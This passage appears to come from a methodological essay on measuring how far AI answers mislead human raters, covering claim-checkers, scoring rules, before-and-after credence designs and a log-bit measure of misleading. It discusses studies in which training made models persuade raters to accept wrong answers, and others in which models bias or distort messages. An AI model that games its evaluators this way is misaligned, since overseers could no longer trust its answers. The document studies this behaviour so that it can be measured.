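| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 69% | 42% | 73% | 65% |

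EAVer's lead deserves some caution because its developers ran this comparison. More importantly, even the best of these checkers marked more than a third of the unsupported claims as supported. This error, false support, is the automated counterpart of false acceptance, so a checker that makes it this often can't supply the gold label for a study of whether people accept too much. "Unsupported" also differs from "false", since a true claim may lack evidence in the documents the checker found.

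The extraction scores probably understate how well the checkers extract claims. The comparison matched claims by the similarity of their wording, so a checker could lose marks for dividing a sentence differently from the annotators. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked by hand 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer it came from, although another 13 made no sense without their context. An answer can therefore be split accurately in more than one way, but the choice still matters because the size of the pieces affects the checker's verdicts. For this reason, *ElementCheck* (2026) proposes checking the factual elements of whole sentences and relying less on splitting.

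An average over claims also gives every claim equal weight, regardless of importance. An answer with nineteen true background claims and one wrong dose scores 95%, and a policy rewarded for that score could raise it by adding true but trivial claims.

An answer can mislead even when every claim in it is true. In an example from *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025), Mike is violent towards Amy, who later leaves him and goes out with John. If the text puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence. Zheng and colleagues built 1,303 test cases from TV and book summaries by shuffling the events and having a language model tell them as though they had happened in the new order. FActScore had a 50.5% chance of scoring an accurate summary above a shuffled one, about the same as guessing. The best evaluator, GPT-4o mini given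 each text whole, reached 64.2%. Larger current models may do better.

The shuffled texts give a false order of events, which is lost when they are split into separate claims. Zheng, Lapata and Pan's own checker treats the order as a further fact to verify, and it beats the other claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. An experimenter can do the same by including "the violence came before the outing" among the states.

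Omissions are harder to measure because there is no claim to extract. Researchers who care about them score them separately. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, includes a ten-point scale for how much an answer leaves out. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts who assessed answers about scholarly papers noted some kind of incompleteness without being asked about it. One complained that some answers reworded the paper correctly but didn't address the question.

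To count an omission, an experimenter needs a list of the relevant facts that doesn't come from the answer. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, wrote such lists in advance. In one of their dialogues, a seller describes a house with five features to a buyer, and each message can state a feature truly, state it falsely or leave it out. They measured how far the buyer's beliefs were from the true features. This measure agreed with human judgments of deception better than the others they tried, though both the buyer and the judge that estimated its beliefs were language models.

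Their formal model also assumes that silence about a feature leaves the listener's beliefs unchanged, but real listeners may draw conclusions from it. Suppose 30% of drugs of a certain type are dangerous with alcohol, and a user expects a good answer to mention the danger in 90% of cases where it exists. If the answer doesn't mention it, the user's credence that the drug is dangerous should fall from 30% to about 4%. If the drug is dangerous, the silence has badly misled this user. A user who expected no such warnings would stay at 30%, and Fallis and Lewis would describe the silence as keeping that user in the dark rather than deceiving them.

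### Partly right answers and disputed labels

Many answers are partly right and partly wrong. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), experts in life-cycle assessment (the accounting of a product's environmental effects) judged that 37.2% of answers contained something incorrect or misleading. They had only a yes-or-no choice, so an otherwise good answer could get this label for a single error. Reviewers also sometimes marked accurate answers as incorrect or misleading because of their explanation or formatting. Because the label mixes content with presentation, an experimenter who uses it as the state of the world can't tell whether presentation misled anyone.

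Verdicts on finer scales can be hard to combine. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) note that one organisation uses a six-point scale and another uses a five-point scale that ends in "uncheckable", with no agreed way to convert between them. An experimenter therefore can't simply pool the two organisations' verdicts as gold labels.

Even yes-or-no labels can be wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) took 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each labelled by whether a document supports a statement, after filtering out statements that nobody could verify. Language models flagged 344 examples with doubtful labels, and human reviewers concluded that 117 of those labels were wrong (6.7% of the total) and 159 examples were ambiguous (9.1%). The verdict on one ambiguous example depended on knowing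 that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. The true figures could be higher, because nobody rechecked the other 1,405 examples. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, one specialised checker fell from second place to fifth.

Incorrect labels distort a false-acceptance rate because some of the "wrong" answers that raters accept are right. They usually distort a comparison between two such rates less. Suppose that 7% of the answers labelled wrong are right, that raters accept right answers 75% of the time both before and after training, and that the real false-acceptance rate rises from 45% to 70%. The measured rate would then rise from about 47% to 70%, a rise of 23 points instead of 25. The share of incorrect labels could be larger among questions that two policies both got "wrong", since an incorrect label for a question makes every right answer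 to it look wrong.

More evidence may settle a question whose answer the labellers can't find, but if the wording allows two answers, someone first has to decide which meaning is at issue. Until then, there is no true state for a credence to move away from, so neither rule for "misleading" applies. The experimenter can rewrite ambiguous questions, or set them aside and report how many there were.

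### Choosing the states

States are best defined by what the receiver has to decide. Birch tentatively suggests treating two states as one if they lead to the same payoffs in all circumstances. He notes, however, that real payoffs depend on very fine differences, so almost no states would merge. A looser rule would merge states in which the receiver's best act is the same and the payoffs differ little.

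If a reader will submit the program from the earlier example to a contest without reading it, any error will make the entry fail, so the two error states should be grouped together, and the program misled that reader. Another reader may want a draft to test and repair. For that reader, "fully correct" and "minor error" should be grouped together, and reading the program helped. The same program can therefore mislead one reader and inform another, even when both form the same credences. If nobody knows what the reader will do with an answer, the experimenter can report the result for each plausible decision.

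The experimenter should also choose the states, and list the facts a good answer ought to mention, before collecting any credences. Anyone who has already seen that a rater moved to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) can get either result by choosing which states to merge. Each state needs a gold label that doesn't depend on the raters, which limits how fine the states can be. The APPS tests show whether a program fails, but the number of failed tests is a poor guide to how serious the fault is, because the only test a program fails may cover the case its user cares about. Raters must also be able to report a credence in every state in the time they have.

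The QuALITY raters had to decide which of two options was right, so those options are the natural states for them. With only two states, the rules for "misleading" must all give the same result. An editor who wanted to print the model's quotations would need a separate state for whether each one was genuine.

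## How can a rater's credence that an answer is correct be measured?

A rater who accepts an answer reveals only that their credence in it is above some threshold. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the threshold was 50%. A rater whose credence in a wrong answer rose from 45% to 55% would have switched from rejecting it to accepting it, raising the false-acceptance rate. A rater whose credence rose from 55% to 95% would have accepted it both times, so the rate would not have changed even though the rise was four times as large.

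The share of raters who accept an answer can also differ from the average credence of all raters. If 70% accept, the average could be as low as 35% (if those who accept are all barely above 50% and the rest are at 0%) or as high as 85% (if those who accept are all certain and the rest are at exactly 50%).

A preference between two answers is even less informative. Someone who votes for one reply over another on Chatbot Arena may think that both are right, that both are wrong, or just that the winner is better written. To find out how sure people are that an answer is right, an experimenter has to ask them.

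### Why one reading isn't enough

A final credence doesn't show which way the rater's credence changed. Someone who ends up 65% sure of the wrong option was misled if the passage alone would have left them at 50%, but moved closer to the truth if it would have left them at 80%.

Wen and colleagues do not describe measuring raters' credence before they saw the answer. Comparing the two policies shows which one left raters more convinced, but not whether either changed the credence they would have had from the passage alone. Assuming that every rater started at 50% is risky because the wrong option on each question was the most popular wrong one, so many readers may lean towards it before seeing a model's argument for it.

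Persuasion researchers routinely measure agreement before and after an attempt to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Most participants then talked with a language model that tried to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the same statements again. The study estimated the conversation's effect as the difference between the groups' second ratings, adjusted for their first ratings.

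The control group matters because people's answers can change for other reasons, such as having longer to think. In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat with a model about a neutral topic, so that the effect of chatting with a model at all would cancel out.

The first reading also helps to interpret the size of a shift. In the 2026 experiments, AI systems out-persuaded people by 8.7 points among participants whose initial agreement was fairly low (the 25th percentile), but by only 3.7 points among those whose initial agreement was fairly high (the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move. The same would apply to raters, since an argument that raises a credence from 50% to 80% can't add 30 points to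 a credence of 90%.

The timing of the second measurement also matters. When the 2025 team contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. A credence reported seconds after reading an answer may therefore poorly predict what the reader will believe a month later, though it is the right measure for a rater who must give a verdict immediately.

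These trials can't show whether anyone was misled in the signaling-game sense. No gold label exists for whether Britain should adopt a policy, so a change in agreement isn't a move towards or away from the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues did check the accuracy of the models' factual claims. When a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies, the persuasive effect of the open-source models rose by 2.3 points and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 points. But they measured participants' agreement with the policy, not their belief in those claims. A study of misleading answers could keep this design and ask participants about a checkable fact instead of a policy.

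### Paying for honest reports

Raters can report any number, so experimenters often pay them according to how accurate it is. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment rule under which reporting one's true credence maximises expected pay. The Brier and log scores, which measure the accuracy of a credence, can both be used as such rules.

Let *p* be the rater's true credence that an answer is right and *r* the credence the rater reports. A Brier rule with a maximum of $4 pays 4 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if the answer is right and 4 × (1 − r²) if it is wrong. The rater's expected pay is

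4 × [1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²] = 4 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²]

The rater controls only the last term, (r − p)², which is zero when the report r equals the rater's true credence p. Any other report reduces expected pay.

A log rule could pay $4 plus the natural logarithm of the probability that the rater gave to the outcome that occurred. If the rater's credence is p and they report r, their expected pay is 4 + p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p, so the rater again maximizes expected pay by reporting their true credence.

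For a rater whose true credence is 70%, the two rules work out as follows.

| Report | Brier: right / wrong | Brier: expected | Log: right / wrong | Log: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.00 / $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.31 / $3.31 | $3.31 |
| 70% | $3.64 / $2.04 | **$3.16** | $3.64 / $2.80 | **$3.39** |
| 90% | $3.96 / $0.76 | $3.00 | $3.89 / $1.70 | $3.24 |
| 100% | $4.00 / $0.00 | $2.80 | $4.00 / unlimited loss | Unlimited loss |

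The log rule's unlimited loss is impractical because people who report 100% are sometimes wrong. Experimenters who use the rule have to limit reports to a range such as 1% to 99%. The Brier rule needs no such limit, but it gives raters little incentive to avoid small misreports. Reporting 80% instead of 70% costs this rater four cents on average.

*Belief elicitation and learning* (Holt, 2026) describes another weakness of the Brier rule, which it calls the quadratic scoring rule. A rater who dislikes risk can report 50% and receive the same amount whether or not the answer is correct. In the table, an honest report earns 16 cents more on average than a report of 50%, but it also carries a 30% chance of earning only $2.04, so some raters will choose the certain $3.00.

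### How Wen and colleagues paid for confidence

The raters of programs chose from five options: the code is correct (with 100% or 75% confidence), unsure (50%), or the code is wrong (with 75% or 100% confidence). Their pay depended on both the verdict and the confidence. Here *p* is the rater's credence in whichever verdict they favour, so it is at least 0.5.

| Confidence chosen | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.75 |
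|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | 1 + 8p | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | 2 + 2p | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | 2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Claiming certainty always has the highest expected pay. It beats answering 75% whenever *p* is above 1/6 and beats answering "unsure" whenever *p* is above 1/8, and *p* is always above both. A rater with no idea whether a program works would earn $5 on average by picking a side at random and claiming to be certain, compared with $2 for answering "unsure".

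A risk-averse rater could reasonably choose 75%, because it pays at least $2, while 100% might pay only $1. But risk aversion could never be a reason to choose "unsure", because 75% pays $2 even when the verdict is wrong and $4 when it is right. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme isn't a proper scoring rule, so they warn against reading the labels as probabilities.

However, raters didn't just maximise their pay, since the rise in accepted wrong programs came mainly from programs they labelled 75%. A rater who was 75% sure gave up half of their expected pay by reporting it. The label could reflect an honest estimate, a dislike of risk, or a reluctance to call any program bug-free, and the data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

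The raters who judged answers to questions had a similar five-level scale, from "The answer is A (100% confidence)" to the same for B. That wording suits a signaling-game analysis because it concerns the answer options, not the model. But these raters' pay depended only on whether the verdict was correct, so they had no financial reason to choose 75% over 100% or the reverse.

This does little to undermine the accept/reject verdicts, because both schemes reward picking the side the rater thinks is more likely, and measuring a false-acceptance rate requires nothing more. Different payments would have measured credences better. A Brier rule with the same $9 maximum would pay a rater who is right or wrong, respectively, $9.00 or nothing for 100% confidence, $8.44 or $3.94 for 75%, and $6.75 either way for "unsure". A risk-neutral rater would then do best to choose the label closest to their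 true credence, which is "unsure" up to 62.5%, 75% up to 87.5%, and 100% above that.

### When raters misunderstand the payment rule

Economists devised the binarized scoring rule to deal with risk aversion. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, the experimenter calculates the error in a person's report and draws a random number. The person wins a fixed prize if the error is smaller than the number, and a smaller prize otherwise. Because there are only two possible prizes, anyone who prefers more money to less should want the best chance of the larger one, however they feel about risk, and reporting honestly gives them that chance.

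In practice, the rule can lead people to misreport their beliefs. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, found that when participants had transparent information about the incentives, the error rate was above 40% and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Truth-telling was most common when the researchers withheld the numerical details. The published version, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), also reports that most people who chose directly among the payments on offer didn't choose the one that is best in theory. The false reports were systematically too close to the centre. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* re-analysed the original data and confirmed this bias.

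If raters reported credences closer to 50% than the ones they hold, misleading answers would look less misleading than they are. For example, if a wrong answer raises raters' credence from 50% to 90% but they report 80%, the experimenter records a shift of 30 points instead of 40.

Holt recommends replacing these repairs with a menu of choices. In a typical version, each row asks the rater to choose between winning a prize if the model's answer is right and winning the same prize with a stated chance, such as 60%. A rater who is 70% sure of the answer should bet on it in every row where the stated chance is below 70% and take the stated chance in the rest. The experimenter then picks one row at random and pays according to the rater's choice in it. The rater doesn't have to understand a formula, but a three-minute limit is too short for filling in a menu twice per question.

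Simply asking raters for their credence may be good enough. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a study by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon that compared complex payment rules with plain unpaid questions and found that the rules' theoretical advantages didn't always produce better data. However, unpaid raters may be more careless and more likely to answer 50% by default. A reasonable compromise is to use a proper scoring rule, tell raters truthfully that honest reports are designed to earn the most on average, and give the formula only to those who ask.

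### How well people's credences track the truth

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured credences directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people questions with an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and, usually, the model's explanation, then asked for the probability that the answer was right. Each participant judged 40 answers for a flat fee, with no reward for accuracy.

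Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this ability is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher credence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. With the models' normal explanations, participants averaged about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third kind, about nine words long, stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations raised participants' credences but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest kind.

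Steyvers and colleagues did not measure participants' credences before showing them the answer. But they balanced the styles across questions and participants, so people who saw the long version of an explanation should have started with about the same credences, on average, as those who saw the bare statement. The difference in their credences after reading therefore measures the effect of the extra words. Measuring the effect of the answer itself would require a group that saw only the question.

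Participants were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, giving high probabilities to many wrong answers. When a *calibrated* rater gives answers a 70% probability of being correct, about 70% of them are, and these participants were far from calibrated. However, Steyvers and colleagues had picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence evenly, and the two models got only about half of the selected multiple-choice questions right. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have looked overconfident just because of this selection.

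Forty judgments per person were also too few to measure each participant's calibration, so Steyvers and colleagues pooled everyone's answers. Pooling can hide individual errors. Suppose two raters each give the same number of answers a 70% chance of being correct, and 90% of those answers are correct for one rater but 50% for the other. Their pooled judgments look perfectly calibrated, even though the first rater is underconfident and the second is overconfident.

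An average shift can hide large individual shifts. If one rater's credence in a wrong answer rises from 50% to 90% and another's falls from 50% to 10%, the average shift is zero, even though the answer badly misled the first rater. An experimenter should therefore keep each rater's before and after readings and report the spread of the shifts as well as their mean.

### Ratings that change by themselves

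A before-and-after design assumes that a rater who learned nothing new would give roughly the same number twice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether ratings used in RLHF are that stable. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model replies, one annotator saw the same friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

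Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

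The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so different scores were appropriate. For the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, about 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points, which is still a lot.

A rater who has three minutes for a 5,000-token passage may well form a credence on the spot and might form a different one the next day, even though correctness is a matter of fact. Ghafouri and colleagues do accept that judgments of clear differences in quality are probably more stable than judgments about values.

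Suppose each report contains a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between two reports then has a standard deviation of about 21 points, so one rater's move from 50% to 65% is weak evidence of a real change. Averaging over 100 raters reduces the standard error of the difference to about 2 points, which would make a real shift of 15 points obvious. But averaging reduces only random error. If longer answers make everyone report higher numbers without raising their actual credence, adding raters won't correct that bias.

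A coarse scale adds further noise. If raters round to the nearest label on the five-level scale, a move from 60% to 65% is recorded as a 25-point shift, from "unsure" (50%) to 75%, while a move from 40% to 60% is recorded as no change. A scale from 0 to 100 avoids this, but people still favour round numbers. "50%" is especially ambiguous, because a rater can choose it when the evidence is evenly balanced or when they have no idea.

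### A workable procedure

Asking a rater for an initial credence may affect the credence they report after reading the model's argument. A rater who has just typed "30%" may want to defend that number, or may read the argument more critically after searching the passage alone. The second round of reading also gives the rater more time with the passage, which could change their mind regardless of what the model wrote.

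1. Train raters on practice questions, telling them after each one which option was right, until they understand that about seven in ten of their "70%" answers should turn out to be correct.
2. Give the rater the passage, the question and the two options for three minutes. Then ask how likely it is that option A is right, from 0 to 100, with a separate box for "I have no idea" so that 50% has only one meaning. Someone who ticks the box still has to enter a number.
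3. Assign the rater at random to see the reference policy's answer, the trained policy's answer, or no answer. Everyone gets another three minutes with the passage.
4. Ask the same question again on the same scale, and also ask for a verdict. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured behaviour as well as attitudes because research in other fields had found that effects on the two don't always match. Credences and verdicts may come apart too.
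5. Have a random third of the raters skip the first report but otherwise do everything the same. If their second reports match those of the other raters, asking for the first one probably did little harm.
6. Pay by a Brier rule on one report, chosen at random from all those the rater gave. Paying for both reports on a question would let a cautious rater hedge one against the other.
7. Some days later, repeat a few questions with the options in the opposite order. A rater who gave 70% to option A should now give about 30%, and the typical discrepancy shows how noisy the reports are.

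The group that saw no answer shows how much raters' credence changes without one. Suppose credence in the wrong option rises from 45% to 70% among raters who saw the trained policy's answer, but falls from 45% to 40% among those who only kept reading. The answer then raised credence by 30 points, not 25.

The first question must be different for programs, because a rater can't judge a program before seeing it. The experimenter can show raters the problem and ask how likely it is that the program they are about to see is correct. Since raters don't know which policy wrote the program, their starting credences should be the same on average for both policies.

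The procedure takes at least six minutes per question instead of three. Wen and colleagues' study already took 150 hours of raters' time, so an experimenter with the same number of hours would have to use about half as many questions, or fewer because the control group also needs raters' time.

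## How is the size of a misleading effect calculated?

The size of a misleading effect can be calculated from a gold label for the truth and a rater's credence in the right option before and after an answer. The measure is the logarithm of the later credence divided by the earlier one. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, so doubling a probability is a change of +1 bit and halving it is −1 bit. A rater whose credence falls from 50% to 40% loses 0.32 bits, and one whose credence falls from 11% to 1% loses 3.46 bits. Subtraction would give a loss of ten percentage points for both, although the second change is far bigger because the odds against the truth go from about 8 to 1 to 99 to 1. Taking logarithms also lets successive changes add up.

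### The shift from one signal

When a sender sends signal m in state s, the signal shifts the probability of the true state by

log2 [P(s | m) / P(s)]

A shift is positive if it is towards the truth and negative if it is away from it. In the mating game, a display raises the probability that a male is high quality from 1/4 to 1/2. If he is high quality, that is a shift of +1 bit. If he is low quality, the probability of the true state falls from 3/4 to 1/2, a shift of −0.58 bits.

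Skyrms's measure of the quantity of information in a signal, which Godfrey-Smith sets out in his review, averages the log ratios of all the states and weights each by its updated probability:

information in m = Σ P(sᵢ | m) × log2 [P(sᵢ | m) / P(sᵢ)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the updated probabilities moved from the prior ones. For the display, it is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.58), or 0.21 bits. It is never negative, and it is the same whichever kind of male is displaying, because it doesn't measure whether the probabilities moved toward the truth or away from it. A study that reported only this quantity couldn't separate misleading answers from helpful ones.

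Averaging the quantity over all signals gives the *mutual information* between state and signal. Half of the males display, and a display carries 0.21 bits. The other half don't, and the absence of a display carries 0.42 bits because it proves that a male is low quality. The average is 0.31 bits, which is also the average shift towards the truth for a female who reads both signals correctly.

### When the rater misreads the signal

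Raters may not read signals correctly, so the calculation needs two probabilities. P(s | m) is the probability that the signal warrants, meaning how often state s actually holds when the sender sends m. Q(s | m) is the credence the rater ends up with. Suppose for now that the rater starts with the correct prior, P(s). The change in the rater's log accuracy then splits into two parts:

log2 [Q(s | m) / P(s)] = log2 [P(s | m) / P(s)] − log2 [P(s | m) / Q(s | m)]

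The first part is the shift that the signal warrants, and the second is the cost of misreading it. Over many answers, the first part averages out to the mutual information. For any given signal, the states occur with the frequencies P(s | m), so the second part averages out to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between what the signal warrants and what the rater believes. Therefore:

average change in log accuracy = mutual information − average divergence of Q from P

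With weather forecasts in mind, Bröcker (2008) proved more generally, in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, that the same kind of split works for any strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier score. Bröcker groups cases by the forecast, whereas the formula above groups them by the signal.

Neither term on the right can be negative. If the rater is calibrated for every signal, the second term is zero, so the average change can't be a loss and the answers can't mislead the rater on average. A single answer can still mislead a calibrated rater, just as a low-quality male's display misleads a female who knows exactly how often such males display.

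A rater who reads every signal correctly gains log accuracy on average even within a single state. If "the model's answer is wrong" is one of the states, this rater gains on average from the wrong answers alone, because the gains from those that look bad outweigh the losses from those that look good. But this depends on how the states are defined. If the states are the two options, a wrong answer that looks just like a right one can still move this rater away from the truth.

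A predictable distortion need not mislead a calibrated receiver. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had language models observe a number between 0 and 1 and send a receiver a message about it. The receiver wanted to guess the number exactly, while the model's payoff was highest if the guess was too high by a fixed amount. In the standard versions of the game, the models mostly announced the true number plus that amount. A receiver who knows this habit can subtract the excess and recover the number, but one who takes the message literally will guess too high. *Truth and Deception* (2026) similarly finds, in a theoretical model, that predictable bias doesn't distort the receiver's belief.

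### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented, but the false-acceptance rates are close to those in the task-specific run by Wen and colleagues. Half of each policy's answers are right. The rater can judge an answer only by whether it sounds persuasive.

| Per 1,000 answers | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, persuasive | 350 | 375 |
| Wrong, persuasive | 200 | 325 |
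| Right, unpersuasive | 150 | 125 |
| Wrong, unpersuasive | 300 | 175 |
| P(right given persuasive) | 0.636 | 0.536 |
| P(right given unpersuasive) | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| Mutual information | 0.067 bits | 0.009 bits |

The reference policy sounds persuasive on 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Training raises these figures to 75% and 65%. Persuasiveness is now nearly as common among wrong answers as among right ones, so the rater can infer much less from it about whether an answer is right.

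Suppose the raters learned to judge answers by reading the reference policy's answers. They are 63.6% sure that a persuasive answer is correct and 33.3% sure that an unpersuasive one is, and they keep these credences when they judge the trained policy's answers. The next table compares them with raters who have adapted to the trained policy.

| Trained policy's answer | Share of answers | Shift, old reading | Shift, adapted reading |
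|---|---|---|---|
| Right, persuasive | 37.5% | +0.35 bits | +0.10 bits |
| Wrong, persuasive | 32.5% | −0.46 bits | −0.11 bits |
| Right, unpersuasive | 12.5% | −0.58 bits | −0.26 bits |
| Wrong, unpersuasive | 17.5% | +0.42 bits | +0.22 bits |
| **Average** | | **−0.019 bits** | **+0.009 bits** |

Raters who keep the old reading would be better off without the trained policy's answers. The formula gives the same result, since 0.009 bits of information minus 0.028 bits of misreading is −0.019 bits. The net loss is small because gains on right answers nearly cancel the losses on wrong ones. On wrong answers, these raters lose 0.15 bits on average, while adapted raters gain about 0.01.

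The calculation assumed that the raters started with a correct credence. If they instead start out thinking that 80% of the model's answers are right, and still end up at 63.6% or 33.3%, the trained policy's answers will produce a measured average *gain* of 0.30 bits, even though the raters' final credences are exactly as inaccurate as in the original calculation. Almost any answer would have helped them by making them less sure of a model they had greatly overrated.

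### Adapted raters still accept wrong answers

Adapted raters think a persuasive answer has a 53.6% chance of being right. If they accept any answer they think is more likely right than wrong, they accept every persuasive answer, just as unadapted raters do. Both groups therefore have a false-acceptance rate of 65%, up from 40% under the reference policy.

Verdicts alone can't show why false acceptance rose. Raters may trust persuasive answers more than they should. They may also know exactly how weak persuasiveness is as evidence of a correct answer, but accept because they have to give a verdict and the odds still slightly favour accepting.

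The result also depends on the 50% threshold. Adapted raters who needed to be 60% sure would reject every answer, including the correct ones, so their false-acceptance rate would drop to zero.

Wen and colleagues' raters didn't know which policy had written an answer, so they couldn't have adapted to each policy separately. In the invented example, persuasive answers from an equal mixture of the two policies are right 58% of the time. A rater who had learned this would trust the trained policy's persuasive answers slightly too much and the reference policy's slightly too little. To test whether people can adapt, an experimenter would have to show some raters only the trained policy's answers, with feedback on which were right.

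### Sorting free text into types

The example had only two signals, but real answers are almost all different, so P(s | m) can't come from counting how often each exact text was right. A text that appears once was right either 100% or 0% of the time. Using these frequencies would mean that anyone who saw a wrong answer would know it was wrong, so no answer would ever be misleading under P. Putting all the answers into a single group has the opposite problem, because knowing an answer's group then gives no information about whether it is right. The experimenter has to choose a grouping between these two extremes.

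The choice can change the result a lot. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the experimenter also checks whether the quotations in the trained policy's persuasive answers appear in the passage.

| Trained policy's persuasive answers | Right | Wrong | P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quotations genuine | 300 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Some quotations fabricated | 75 | 225 | 0.25 |

The same 1,000 answers now carry 0.138 bits on average instead of 0.009. A persuasive wrong answer with a fabricated quotation no longer counts as misleading under P, because answers of that type are usually wrong and a careful reader who sees one should move towards the truth. If raters adapted to these finer types, their false-acceptance rate would be 20% instead of 65%, but they would also accept only 60% of right answers instead of 75%.

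Splitting a type never reduces the information, as Bröcker shows for proper scores in general. But the finest types aren't necessarily best, because types should depend on features that the receiver can notice in the time available. For example, they can depend on whether quotations are accurate when the receivers are raters who can search the passage, but not when they are ordinary users who have only the answer.

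Finer types don't change the overall loss for raters who ignore quotations. If these raters keep the old reading, their average change is still −0.019 bits, now made up of 0.138 bits of available information minus 0.157 bits of misreading. The experimenter can calculate the overall figure without P, by working out each rater's shift from the two credences and the gold label and then averaging the shifts. Sorting the answers into types matters only for explaining a loss, which could come from answers that contain few clues or from raters who miss the clues that are there.

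Bröcker's version groups answers by the credence that raters reported, which avoids the need to sort text. It measures how well those credences separated right answers from wrong ones and how far they were from the actual frequencies. It can't be used to tell whether the text contained further clues that all the raters missed.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues found out by accident how much the sorting of text can affect a score. They scored messages from 0 (no information about the number) to 1 (full information). In one version of their game, they told the models how many intervals to divide the range into. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.170 in one condition, although 80% of its messages there correctly stated the intervals that the theory predicts. The decoding program had been taking the first figure in each message, so it turned "Interval 7" into 7 and a message that placed the number between 0.51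 and 0.74 into 0.51. When they decoded each format separately, the same messages scored 0.540. The original analysis had not revealed the error, which they found by checking the messages themselves. They recommend that studies of this kind always include a measure that doesn't depend on a fitted decoder.

Small samples cause the opposite error. If an experimenter sorts 250 answers into 50 types that have nothing to do with correctness, the types will appear to carry about 0.14 bits by chance alone. With two types the bias is about 0.003 bits, but 250 answers are often too few to distinguish the trained policy's 0.009 bits from zero. The experimenter should fix the types in advance, or estimate P from one part of the data and test it on another, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues did with their decoder.

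### What the log measure misses

The log shift depends only on the probability of the true state. This is enough when there are two states, but with more than two, it can fail to reflect serious harm. A commenter on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* imagines someone looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of witnesses are honest, and the rest send the seeker in the opposite direction. Suppose the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the witness may be hostile, so the log shift is +0.42 bits. But the probability for south rises to 2/3, and the seeker walks directly away from the object.

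The Brier score reflects this, worsening from 0.75 to 0.89, because it also counts the misplaced confidence in south. Fallis and Lewis leave the choice of measure open, so an experimenter with three or more states should probably report both scores.

The Brier score, unlike the log score, also needs no limit on the credences raters report. In the invented example, the two scores lead to the same conclusion. With no answer, the Brier score is 0.500. The trained policy's answers worsen it to 0.512 for raters who keep the old reading and improve it to 0.494 for those who adapt.

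### Published measures of belief change

Abdulhai and colleagues designed their "belief misalignment" score for whole dialogues. In their house-selling task, a listener has a belief between 0 and 1 about each feature of the house, and the truth about each feature is 0 or 1. To calculate the score, they add up the gaps between belief and truth after the dialogue, subtract the total gap before it, and divide by the number of messages the seller sent. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth.

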